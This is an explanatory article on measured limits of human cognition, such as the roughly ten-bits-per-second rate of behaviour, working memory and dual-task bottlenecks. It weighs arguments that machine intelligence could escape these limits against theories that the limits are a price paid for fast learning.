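# Human processing limits and machine intelligence: whether narrow conscious capacity and slow thought are accidents of the brain or the price of intelligence

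## Human processing limits and the claim that machines could escape them

A processing limit is a bound on how much a mind or machine can handle at once (its capacity) or per second (its speed). Psychologists have measured these limits in people since the 1950s. People select actions at about ten bits of information a second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or memorising a deck of cards. They can keep about four separate items in mind at once. When two tasks call for decisions at nearly the same time, people make them one after the other.

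Writers on intelligence disagree about why human conscious thought is slow and can hold only a little at once. Some think these limits are accidents of biology, so a machine could think much as people do but far faster and about far more at once. Others think the limits follow from something an intelligent system needs, such as quick learning or the ability to recombine familiar ideas, so a machine that learns as quickly and flexibly as a person may have them too.

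### The case for escape

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of Intelligence Explosion's online book about machines more intelligent than people, argues that human general ability is limited by slow neurons and the need for a primate's skull to fit through the birth canal, and that it is not a natural plateau. The chapter calls the gap in intelligence between Einstein and a village idiot tiny compared with the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. It argues that a machine could pass signals millions of times faster than a nerve fibre, that its builders could keep adding circuits until it filled a building, and that it could inspect and edit its own procedures, which people can hardly do at all.

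*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the laws of physics don't rule out minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and exchange experiences. It adds that a machine might not need to outperform people at everything, since a strong lead in one or two abilities may be enough for a decisive advantage.

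Some neuroscientists also see the narrowness of human thought as a defect. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the survey behind the ten-bit estimate, Zheng and Meister (2024) ask why a party guest follows only one conversation when following a hundred would be more useful. They call this restriction "a deplorable bug, not a feature". They expect machines that think at kilobits per second to take over the roads, and advise people to stay off those roads, as snails should stay off highways.

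The most detailed argument is Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people are not necessarily anywhere near them. This answers an objection raised at the start of the paper, that extra intelligence may be worth little past some point because the world is hard to predict, small measurement errors grow over time, and looking further ahead can take exponentially more computation.

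To estimate the distance, Sotala looks at what human experts do. They have many mental representations, or learned patterns, which let a fire officer, for example, recognise an ordinary kitchen fire and notice when one behaves oddly. They also run mental simulations, combining these patterns to work out what will happen next. Working memory, the small store of items a person can keep available and use at once, seems to limit these simulations. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, they tend to stop at about three causal factors and six changes of state, and he suspected working memory was the reason. Computer models already run with thousands of variables, so an AI system with a larger working memory might build much more detailed simulations, though Sotala expects that combining many different kinds of model in one simulation would take a lot of computing power.

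Even small improvements may have large effects. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the rest predicted events 100 days ahead. At least some of these top forecasters spent only a few hours a day on their predictions, and Sotala infers that they probably did not weigh vastly more factors than the others.

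Sotala also sketches a machine with several streams of attention, based on LIDA, a computer model of the human mind. In LIDA, small programs form coalitions that compete for attention. Only the winning coalition's content goes out to the rest of the system, which then selects a single action. In Sotala's variant, every coalition above some threshold would proceed with its own copy of the machinery for choosing actions, and a supervising stream would divide resources among them. To forecast Saudi oil policy, this machine would investigate the kingdom's finances and world demand at the same time and combine the results, whereas a person has to put one aside to look into the other.

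These arguments rest on the idea that it would be an odd coincidence if the gains from intelligence ran out exactly where biology limits the human brain. Sotala's list of things that plausibly hold human intelligence back includes the birth canal, the brain's energy needs, the speed of nerve signals, the growing share of a larger brain that goes to wiring, and the unreliability of ion channels, the tiny gates neurons use to produce signals. None of these has anything to do with how useful more intelligence would be. Within the human range, the gains do not seem to run out. In a long study of mathematically and verbally gifted young people, 3 percent of the top quarter later held tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4 percent of the bottom quarter, even though both groups were in the top 1 percent of the population in ability.

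Sotala, however, thinks that someone running a simulated human brain could not widen its working memory by adding RAM, because working memory differs from a computer's RAM. People with more working memory may just be better at separating relevant information from irrelevant, in which case the limit would depend more on organisation than on size. The argument from coincidence is strong for skull volume, fuel and signal speed, but it applies to the four-item limit only if one of those constraints causes that limit, which is the point in dispute.

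### The case that the limits pay for something

Musslick and Cohen observe in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* that most general theories of human cognition assume limits on multitasking without explaining them. Their explanation begins with shared representations. A shared representation is one internal code used for several tasks or objects, instead of a separate code for each.

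Suppose a system has to register objects of ten possible colours at ten possible places in a scene. It could keep a separate code for each of the hundred combinations, or it could keep ten codes for colours and ten for places and describe an object by joining one of each. The second method needs only twenty codes, and a system that has learned "blue" in one place can recognise it everywhere.

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) proposes that overlap between codes explains why working memory is so small. If one blue object is in the upper left and another is in the lower right, both descriptions contain the same code for blue, so the system can confuse them. If the lower object is red, the codes for blue, red, upper left and lower right are all active together, and nothing records which colour goes with which place. A system with a hundred separate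 codes would avoid these errors, known as interference, but it would have to learn every combination from scratch.

The same reasoning applies to tasks as well as objects. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020) argue in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* that tasks with shared codes are quicker to learn but harder to perform together. On this view, a limit on doing several things at once need not be a fault. *A Formal Approach to Modeling the Cost of Cognitive Control* (2017) attributes this limit to the purpose of cognitive control (the deliberate steering of thought and action), which is to keep tasks from interfering with one another.

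*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reaches a similar position by a different argument. Its model of decision-making restricts the complexity of an agent's strategies because this helps the agent learn and generalise, not because neural computation imposes the restriction. A second pathway lets the agent bypass the restriction and form elaborate codes for particular tasks. A system might therefore be limited in one part but not in another.

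Musslick, Cohen and their collaborators wrote much of this literature, so agreement among the papers is weaker support than the same number of independent papers would provide. Their theory is also about organisation, while most of the case that machines could escape human limits concerns speed and size, so both could be right about different limits.

### Three possibilities and a test

A given limit might be contingent, meaning that it comes from how brains happen to be built or fuelled, and that a designer could lift it without losing ability elsewhere. The obvious candidate is the width of the birth canal, which constrains the size of human brains but not of computers.

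It might instead be a trade-off, a limit that a system can relax only by giving up something else of value, but one that applies only to brains. An animal with more neurons firing more often would need more food, and would die if it could not find enough. A data centre can buy the extra energy it needs.

The limit might instead be a general trade-off that any learning system faces, whatever it is made of. Interference would be an example if it were unavoidable in every system that learns quickly through shared codes. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) suggests this possibility, because it found that making a network larger does not relax the trade-off between fast learning and parallel processing.

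Distinguishing these possibilities requires asking what a system loses when the limit is removed, and whether a system built differently loses it too. If nothing is lost, the limit was an accident. If brains lose something that machines keep, the trade-off is specific to brains. If machines of very different designs also lose it, a general trade-off becomes more likely, but examples alone cannot establish one without a mathematical argument that covers every learning system.

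The test is hard to apply. Researchers cannot switch off a person's working-memory limit, so they have to compare people who have practised a task with people who have not, one species with another, or a network that shares codes with one that does not. The loss may also appear in an ability that nobody thought to measure. The machine must also have the ability in question. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, but it never learned to multiply, so it is no evidence on whether fast learning and narrow capacity go together. Artificial neural networks do learn, but engineers took their basic design from the brain, so a limit common to both might come from that design rather than from learning itself.

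### Bits, entropy and rates

Comparing people with machines requires a unit that fits both. The usual one is the bit, the information gained by identifying one of two equally likely options, such as the result of a fair coin toss. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives the general rule that identifying one of L equally likely options yields log₂ L bits, so the roll of a fair six-sided die yields about 2.58 bits. In the game Twenty Questions, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers supply 20 bits, enough to pick one thing out of about a million.

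Options are seldom equally likely. Entropy, the measure that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, gives the average information when option i has probability pᵢ:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result. Written English is also predictable, so each letter carries between 1.0 and 1.5 bits, rather than the 4.7 bits it would carry if all 26 letters were equally likely.

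*Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives Shannon's formula for the rate of information transmission as R = [U(Y) − U(Y|X)]/t, where U(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, U(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains because of noise once the input is known, and t is the time in seconds. Suppose a person watches a fair coin being tossed and calls out each result, with one call in ten wrong at random. Each call has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 is due to error, so it transmits 0.53 bits. At two calls a second, the rate is a little over 1 bit per second. A channel's capacity is the highest rate it can reach.

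Experimental psychologists began using these measures soon after Shannon published them. In one common kind of experiment, people had to identify a stimulus drawn at random from a known set. Across many studies, their capacity averaged around 2.5 bits per judgement, roughly enough to tell six alternatives apart.

Throughput is the information, in bits per second, that goes into selecting a person's or machine's actions for a task. The task determines which differences between actions count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that a typist changes the text by striking a different key, but not by striking the same key a little harder. Without a task, the entropy of a movement would depend on whether the observer measured it in centimetres or microns. Throughput also leaves out the work behind a choice, so a chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of two equally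 good moves has produced a single bit.

### Serial and parallel processing

A system works in parallel when it handles many things at once, and serially when it handles them one after another. The eye works in parallel. Zheng and Meister describe a million output signals from the retina, each computed separately from a small part of the image. Deliberate thought looks serial by comparison, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time.

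Some problems can be split up and worked on in parallel, while others must be solved one step at a time. A hundred people can search a hundred rooms in the time one person needs to search one. But they can't follow a chain of forwarding addresses any faster than one person can, because each address is known only at the previous stop. Neurons are slow, so brains are poorly suited to long sequences of steps. Intelligence Explosion estimates that a brain can rapidly perform at most about a hundred steps in sequence, which is why it relies so heavily on parallel work.

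### What a language model does in one pass

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, combine the two ways of working. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends all the lists through a stack of layers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

Within each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens. In the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it burst", the model has to connect "it" with "ball". Attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to "it", converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If "ball" gets most of the weight, the list of numbers for "it" then contains mostly information about the ball. The layer then processes each token's list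 separately before passing it to the next layer.

A layer does this for every token of the input in parallel, but the layers run in sequence and their number is fixed. A model with 80 layers uses all 80 in a single pass, whether the question is easy or hard. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the model processes its input in parallel but produces its output one token at a time. It can gain further steps by writing out intermediate reasoning before its answer and reading it back, which is called chain of thought.

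The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account in one pass. In many current models it is hundreds of thousands of tokens, the length of a long book. Sotala's caution about RAM also applies to comparing this figure with the four-item limit of human working memory, because having access to a text is different from keeping several of its objects apart and using them together. A model that describes all its objects with the same codes can confuse them in the same way as the system with two blue objects.

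## Human behaviour at about ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, based their estimate of about ten bits a second on published results from typing studies, memory contests, video games and laboratory experiments. They calculated the information rate in each and found similar numbers.

### From keystrokes to bits

They apply Shannon's measure to a person's actions in a particular task. The information in those actions is

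I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the entropy of the possible actions and H(A|C) is the part due to noise, such as typing errors, which nobody could predict even from the full context C (the task and everything the person has done so far). When someone copies a manuscript without a mistake, an observer who has the manuscript can predict every key, so the noise term is zero and only the entropy of the text matters.

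An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. English carries about one bit per character, so the typist's throughput is about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

The result depends on the entropy assumed for English. At 1.5 bits a letter, the top of the usual range, the same typist would reach 15 bits per second. The result also applies to an expert typist. In the typing study behind the calculation, 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024), which is about four bits per second.

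Slow fingers might limit a typist's speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits during inspection, or 11.8 bits per second. Cubers tend to divide their time about equally between inspecting the cube and turning it. If their hands were much slower than their eyes, turning would take most of the time.

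A cuber has to remember the arrangement for only a few seconds, and short-term storage might limit the rate. In the Speed Cards contest, competitors start recalling the order of a shuffled deck five minutes after first seeing it. The 2018 record holder inspected the deck for 12.74 seconds. Since a 52-card deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, that is about 18 bits per second, no lower than the cuber's rate despite the longer wait.

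### How much the figures vary

Zheng and Meister's full list covers a dozen activities.

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Pressing the key for a lit lamp | about 5 | Reaction times |
| Playing Tetris | about 7 | Three or four pieces placed a second |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| Playing StarCraft | 10 | A professional's actions per minute |
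| Moving the arm between targets | 10–12 | Speed and accuracy |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube | 11.8 | 5.5 seconds of inspection |
| Listening to English | about 13 | Narration at 160 words a minute |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 12.74 seconds of inspection |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Letters covered at each pause of the eyes |
| Speaking | 39 | Recordings in 17 languages |
| Recognising drawings | 30–50 | Objects named after a half-second display |

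The lamp and arm-movement figures come from experiments in the early 1950s that first suggested a fixed human rate. W. E. Hick showed people between two and ten lamps and asked them to press the key that matched the one that lit up. Their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added as much time as going from four to eight. Each doubling adds one bit to the choice, and each added bit took the same time, about a fifth of a second. Psychologists call this Hick's law.

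Paul Fitts did something similar for movement. He had people move their forearms rapidly between two targets, and measured the difficulty as log₂(2D/W) bits, where D is the distance between the targets and W is their width. Hitting a target one centimetre wide from sixteen centimetres away has a difficulty of 5 bits, so a person who does it in half a second has a rate of 10 bits per second. People took longer when the targets were narrower or farther apart, but their rate stayed roughly constant.

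The highest figure in the table is about ten times the lowest, so "ten bits" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some of the entries behind it are shaky. The speech estimate still includes much of the redundancy of language, as the original researchers acknowledged. The reading estimate seems high, because Zheng and Meister also describe 700 words a minute as triple a reader's normal rate, which would put ordinary reading at about 20 bits per second. The figure for drawings comes from a 1956 study in which people saw sixteen drawings for half a second and most could name two. If people know about a thousand nouns that can be drawn, each name carries ten bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. This counts only the display time, not any time people spent working out what they had seen after the drawings vanished.

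Other entries may be too low. A T-shaped Tetris piece has 36 possible placements, so choosing one takes about 5.2 bits if all are equally likely. Three or four such placements a second would be 16 to 21 bits per second, more than double the 7 in the table, although a good player's placements are more predictable than that. For StarCraft, a fast strategy game, Zheng and Meister assumed one bit per action, as for English letters, instead of measuring the entropy of the players' actions. That assumption puts a champion at 16.7 bits per second in the most intense battles.

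The figures in the table are too uncertain for fine comparisons between activities. This uncertainty matters little to Zheng and Meister's larger contrast, between the rate at which people act on information and the rate at which their senses take it in.

### A gigabit in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister start their estimate of the input with a single cone, a type of cell in the eye that responds to light in daytime vision. A cone's voltage varies over a range of about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives a capacity of log₂(100²) × 20, or about 270 bits per second. One eye has about 6 million cones, so together they could transmit 1.6 gigabits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a gigabit per second and divide it by the ten bits per second of human behaviour to get 100 million, which they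 call the sifting number.

Some of the filtering happens inside the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and even under strong stimulation they together carry about 100 megabits per second, a tenth or less of what the cones could send.

However, the ratio compares the gigabit per second that cones could transmit if the light varied in the ideal way with the ten bits per second that people actually achieve. A large ratio also needn't mean that anything is wrong, because any system that makes decisions from pictures has to discard most of what is in them. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network that reduces a photograph of 1.2 million bits to one of a thousand categories, or about ten bits. It is harder to explain why a brain with so much machinery makes only one such stream of decisions.

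Zheng and Meister reject the common explanation for this low rate, that neurons are unreliable and the brain has to average over huge numbers of them. A single optic nerve fibre can signal the arrival of its preferred stimulus to within a millisecond, and one neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as well as the whole monkey can. Even at the low firing rates typical of the cortex, a neuron transmits about ten bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour.

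They also reject the idea that most neurons are spares. Many types of neuron in the fruit fly exist in only two copies, one on each side of the brain. In the primate retina, just one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, with little overlap. In people, a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave part of the visual field blind, which would be surprising if the brain kept duplicates.

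Psychologists often say instead that tasks compete for some limited central resource. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister called this account "almost comically unspecific" about what the resource is. Neurons do not seem to be in short supply. A realistic simulation of a simple perceptual decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control, has enough for 5,000 fruit fly brains. These comparisons show that the brain has room for many simple decision circuits, but not that it could run many circuits as flexible as deliberate thought, because a simple circuit, such as a network that sorts photographs, cannot take up a new task on request.

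Zheng and Meister think the difference between parallel and serial processing accounts for much of the gap. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules that analyse small patches of the scene at the same time. The delay between two closely spaced decisions suggests that central processing takes one task at a time. But even a thousand parallel streams of thought at ten bits per second each would leave a ratio of 100,000, and their explanation does not show why thought is serial.

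Zheng and Meister look to evolution to explain why people follow only one train of thought at a time. The first nervous systems probably steered an animal towards food or away from danger. An animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time, so it has no use for pursuing several paths at once. They propose that human thought reuses the same machinery to move through abstract ideas. One hint of this is that memory athletes place the items they have to memorise along an imagined walk through a familiar neighbourhood. Zheng and Meister concede that this doesn't explain how the brain enforces the restriction today.

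They also suggest that the brain may need billions of neurons to produce so small an output because it takes elaborate circuits to change, several times a second, which information guides action. Making tea involves about 45 brief subtasks, and a driver looks back and forth between the road, the mirrors and the speedometer, each of which calls for a different ten bits. Experiments in which an animal repeats one simple task would miss this switching, and Meister proposes modelling how large a circuit it would require. If he is right, the need for flexibility would explain why the brain has so many neurons, but not why they produce only one stream of output.

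### Objections to the number

The most direct objection is that the estimate leaves out most of the brain's control of the body. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

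Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, ten possible positions for each and ten updates a second. This is far too high as an estimate of throughput. The calculation treats each joint's position as independent of the other joints and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier, but a straight knee, for example, will usually still be nearly straight at the next update.

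The true figure for movement could still exceed ten bits per second, because a person walking over rough ground has to control many joints at once. Zheng and Meister analysed published recordings of a tethered fruit fly turning in response to a moving scene and found only 0.62 bits per second in its steering, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in a fly's visual system transmits about the same kind of stimulus. However, their analysis covered only one dimension of the fly's flight.

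Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, calling that argument "pretty airtight", so his objection limits what the ten bits describe. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* gives the example of a skilled cuber, who may choose a face to turn or a learned sequence only a few times a second. The spinal cord, the cerebellum, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube then handle grip, force and timing, none of which counts towards the rate.

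Critics can also object that the choice of task determines the estimate. The same finger movement carries more information in playing the piano than in typing, because exact timing is part of a pianist's performance but is noise in a typist's. Zheng and Meister admit that they could hardly define a throughput for dancing or dreaming, let alone measure one. In their favour, the estimates for activities with very different criteria for success fall within a factor of about ten of each other. But they chose the activities and made many of the assumptions themselves, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen independent measurements would be.

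Zheng and Meister give more attention to the possibility that people take in a great deal that they cannot report. A person who memorised ten bits a second without sleep for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, whereas the brain's connections could store up to 50,000 gigabytes by a generous estimate. To test whether unconscious experience might fill the difference, they consider kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this new distribution perfectly would require only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This example is narrow, because the brain also learns skills such as riding a bicycle, which people acquire by making and correcting many small errors and mostly cannot describe.

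Another objection is that the rate may not be constant. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had eleven people follow a moving target with a joystick and varied how predictable the target's path was. People can follow a predictable target largely by anticipating it, so the researchers separated anticipation from correction. To do this, they used the delay between seeing a change and responding to it, which was about a quarter of a second for ten of the eleven participants. They measured how much information the target's position one delay earlier gave about the hand's present position, beyond what the hand's own recent positions gave.

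This correction rate rose from about 1 bit per second for the most predictable target to about 12 for the least predictable. Hick's law had suggested that the rate stays the same however hard the task is. Lam and Zénon conclude that people put in effort only where it improves their performance.

Their finding counts less against the idea of a ceiling. A predictable target offers little new information to process, just as a manuscript with the same letter on every line would give a typist almost nothing to transmit. Zheng and Meister's claim is about the maximum rate people can reach, and 12 bits per second is close to their figure. But the experiment did not locate the ceiling. The rate was significantly higher for the least predictable target than for any other, so an even less predictable target might have raised it further.

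### An estimate for cognitive control

The figure of about ten bits per second covers the whole process from perception to action. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated the capacity of cognitive control alone at 3 to 4 bits per second in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*.

Thirty people saw one, three or five arrows and had to say which way most of them pointed. The arrows appeared for a quarter of a second to two seconds, and then a pattern of diamonds covered their positions so that people couldn't keep examining them. When all the arrows agreed, people were right about 96 to 98 percent of the time. When three arrows pointed one way and two the other, accuracy fell to 75 percent with two seconds to look and to 56 percent with a quarter of a second, which is barely better than guessing.

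To estimate capacity from accuracy, Wu and colleagues assumed that people repeatedly sample a group of arrows just large enough to form a majority, and stop when all the arrows in it agree. When five arrows are split three to two, only one of the ten possible trios agrees, so a person has to scan 30 arrows on average. People who run out of time have to guess. The scanning speed that best reproduced participants' accuracy gave an average capacity of 3.45, with individuals ranging from 1.00 to 4.55.

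Wu and colleagues define capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of arrows scanned per second, so their figure of 3.45 corresponds to about eleven arrows per second and is not comparable with Zheng and Meister's. Someone who scanned twice as fast would score 4.45, whereas their rate in ordinary bits per second would double. The model also predicted that people would do better with two arrows against one than with four against one, but they did worse, perhaps because a single odd arrow stands out. The experiment does show that people take time to reconcile conflicting evidence, even when there are only five arrows.

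### Why a brain implant might not raise the rate

Elon Musk has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that his company Neuralink should build a faster connection between brains and computers. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through it at about ten bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well. The inspection times of cubers and card memorisers support this prediction, since those people absorb information about as fast as others type it.

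Existing implants are slower than hands and voices. One that decodes imagined handwriting produces 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one for speech reaches 62 words a minute, about half the pace of an expert typist. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people pointing with a mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, but less than 0.5 on the same task with the Brainfingers interface. Better equipment can therefore bring large gains, especially for people who cannot move or speak, but these gains bring users closer to the natural rate and do not show that anyone can exceed it.

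*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* explains why adding electrodes may stop helping. More electrodes record more neural activity, but only some of that activity reveals what a person is thinking, and the person means to express only some of those thoughts. The brain may prepare several words before settling on one, or prepare a movement and cancel it. A device that transmitted all of this would produce more data but no more of what its user wanted to say. Choosing and confirming, which the user still has to do, may be the slow part.

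The same paper suggests that the brain's timing may be tied to the body's. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, but the frequencies of their rhythms have changed little. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has proposed that muscles, whose basic proteins are much the same across mammals, help set the pace of these rhythms. If so, bypassing the muscles would not let the brain run faster than the pace it evolved to keep.

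Paradromics objects that a low rate of decisions does not mean an implant needs little data. Someone who has to shoot left for a picture of a cat and right for a dog makes a one-bit decision, but only after the visual system has processed the whole picture. This is a good reason to put many electrodes in a device that has to restore sight or decode speech reliably, but it is not evidence that the person could make more decisions per second.

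People may form plans or meanings faster than they can express them, since almost every measurement so far relies on what a person does with their body. To show this, an implant user would have to exceed their own best rate by hand or voice for minutes at a time, in a task with right and wrong answers. Researchers would have to subtract errors and the software's predictions from the measured rate. If a program completes a sentence after two words, the remaining words add little to the user's throughput.

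Another test would be to add a second task and see whether the first one suffers. *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface* describes a similar experiment, in which participants balanced balls with both hands while using a brain interface. Their times for the hand task did not change significantly. But the researchers had told them to keep a steady pace instead of going as fast as they could, so the interface may have used capacity that the hand task left free. The result would be stronger evidence if each task alone had been hard enough to occupy a person fully.

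### A sufficient rate and a costly one

Zheng and Meister argue that people can manage with ten bits per second because their ancestors lived where the world changed slowly enough for that rate to suffice, and that people need the full rate only in the worst situations. This explains how people survive at a low rate, but it leaves open whether a higher one would have taken too many resources or was simply never needed.

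Energy would be a weak explanation for the limit if a few thousand extra neurons could support a second stream of decisions. Neural signals use a lot of energy, but the prefrontal cortex already has about a billion neurons, so the increase would be trivial and the limit would look like an accident of the brain. The limit would instead be a trade-off if a second stream interfered with the first or made it harder to switch quickly between tasks, and counting neurons would not reveal this.

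Comparisons with other animals might help decide between these possibilities. Martin Wiener, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told The New York Times that researchers should compare human information rates with those of other species, and that flying insects might be much faster. Zheng and Meister looked for a measurement of a whole fly's throughput and found none. A faster fly would show that a nervous system can select actions at a higher rate than people do. It would show that people could do the same without giving anything up only if it also learned new tasks as readily as they do.

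## Doing two tasks at once

When two signals come in quick succession and each needs a fast response, people respond late to the second, even if both responses are very easy. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Telford demonstrated it in 1931 and named it after the pause a neuron needs before it can fire again.

In a typical experiment, a person says a word when they hear a tone and presses a key when they see a light. The tone comes first, and the experimenter varies the gap before the light. The spoken response usually takes about the same time whatever the gap, but the key press gets slower as the gap shrinks. At short gaps, each millisecond removed can add nearly a millisecond to the key press's reaction time.

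Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed decades of these experiments. The delay also appears when people respond with a hand and a foot, or with the voice and a foot, so difficulty coordinating the two hands can't explain it. Surprise can't explain it either, because the delay persists when the gap between the signals is the same on every trial and almost disappears when the first signal needs no response.

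### The central-bottleneck model

The usual explanation is a central bottleneck, a stage between perception and movement that handles one decision at a time. On this model, people can hear a tone while they see a light, and speak while they press a key, but they can't choose which word to say and which key to press at the same time.

Suppose that in each task perception takes 100 milliseconds, the decision 150 and the movement 100, and that the light comes on 50 milliseconds after the tone.

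| Stage | Tone task (ms) | Light task (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0–100 | 50–150 |
| Waiting | none | 150–250 |
| Decision | 100–250 | 250–400 |
| Movement | 250–350 | 400–500 |

The person finishes the key press 450 milliseconds after the light appears, instead of the 350 it would take alone, so the delay is 100 milliseconds. With these durations, the delay is 150 milliseconds minus the gap, so it disappears once the gap reaches 150 milliseconds.

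The model also predicts that if the decision about the tone takes 30 milliseconds longer, both responses should come 30 milliseconds later. If only the spoken response takes longer to produce, the key press should not be delayed, because the decision stage is already free. Pashler and a colleague tested this by having people answer the first signal with either one key press or three. Three presses took about 489 milliseconds longer than one, but the response to the second signal came only 64 milliseconds later.

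Dimming the second light should not delay the response when the gap between signals is short. If the person needs 130 milliseconds to see the light instead of 100, they are ready to decide at 180 milliseconds but still have to wait until 250. Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller, where a customer can fill in a deposit slip slowly while the teller serves someone else. Experiments confirmed that dimming the second signal matters less at short gaps. A harder decision about the second signal, by contrast, should add the same delay at every gap. When experimenters scrambled the match between shapes and keys, people took about 60 milliseconds longer whatever the gap.

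Pashler concludes that the bottleneck includes choosing a response, retrieving something from memory and rotating an image in the mind. It does not include recognising familiar things. People could search for a green T among green Os and red Ts almost as accurately while they were choosing a response to a tone. (The refractory period therefore differs from the attentional blink, in which people fail to notice the second of two items at all.)

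These experiments show where the delay arises, but not why. The brain may have only one mechanism for choosing responses. Pashler also considers whether it has several that inhibit one another, or whether people do tasks one at a time because the tasks would otherwise disrupt each other.

### Tasks that share codes

Musslick and Cohen argue that the delay can arise without a central processor. In their theory, it occurs when cognitive control holds one task back so that tasks with shared codes don't interfere with each other.

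Suppose a person can name ink colours and read words aloud, and then learns to press a different key for each printed word. Naming colours connects colour to speech, and the new task connects words to the hand. The two tasks have different inputs and outputs, but they can interfere because reading also connects the code for words to speech. If the person tries to name green ink while pressing the key for the word "red", the active word code also starts to produce "red" in speech, which competes with "green".

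The person could avoid the conflict by learning a second code for words that leads only to the hand. This would take longer, because they would have to learn to distinguish the words again instead of reusing what they know from reading.

Such indirect links could explain why a refractory period appears between tasks as different as saying a word for a tone and pressing a key for a light. People can already say where a light is, so the code for its position is connected to speech as well as to hand movements. However, a theorist could find a third task to link almost any pair, and the theory would then explain every result. Musslick and Cohen accept that slow responses alone can't show that tasks share a code. They propose measuring the overlap directly by comparing the patterns of activity that the tasks produce in a network or a brain.

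Networks develop shared codes because training adjusts their connections slightly after each example. If reading aloud and pressing keys both use one code for words, every example of either task improves that code, and a later task involving words can start from it. Practice at one task doesn't help the other when each has its own code. Musslick and Cohen report that networks are more likely to develop shared codes when their tasks depend on the same features of the input.

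### When sharing is worth the wait

Sagiv and colleagues calculated when a rational learner should accept slower work in exchange for faster learning. Their imaginary agent earns one point for each task it gets right. It can perform all the tasks in a trial at once if it uses separate codes, but with shared codes it performs them one after another and loses C points on the second task, 2C on the third and so on.

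Suppose each trial has two tasks. Counting the time spent learning, the agent is right 80 percent of the time with shared codes and 60 percent with separate ones, which take longer to learn. The agent earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points a trial with separate codes and 0.8 × (2 − C) with shared codes, where C is the fraction of the second task's value lost by waiting. The two are equal when C is 0.5, so sharing is better when the wait removes less than half of that value.

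The general break-even cost is

C* = 2E[α](1 − r) / E[α(α − 1)]

where α is the number of tasks in a trial, E is the average over trials, and r is the accuracy of separate codes divided by that of shared codes (0.75 in the example). With four tasks in every trial, the break-even cost falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. It also falls as the period gets longer, because both kinds of code approach perfect accuracy and the head start from sharing matters less. A person who will do a pair of tasks for an afternoon should therefore share codes, while someone who will do the same pair for years should separate them.

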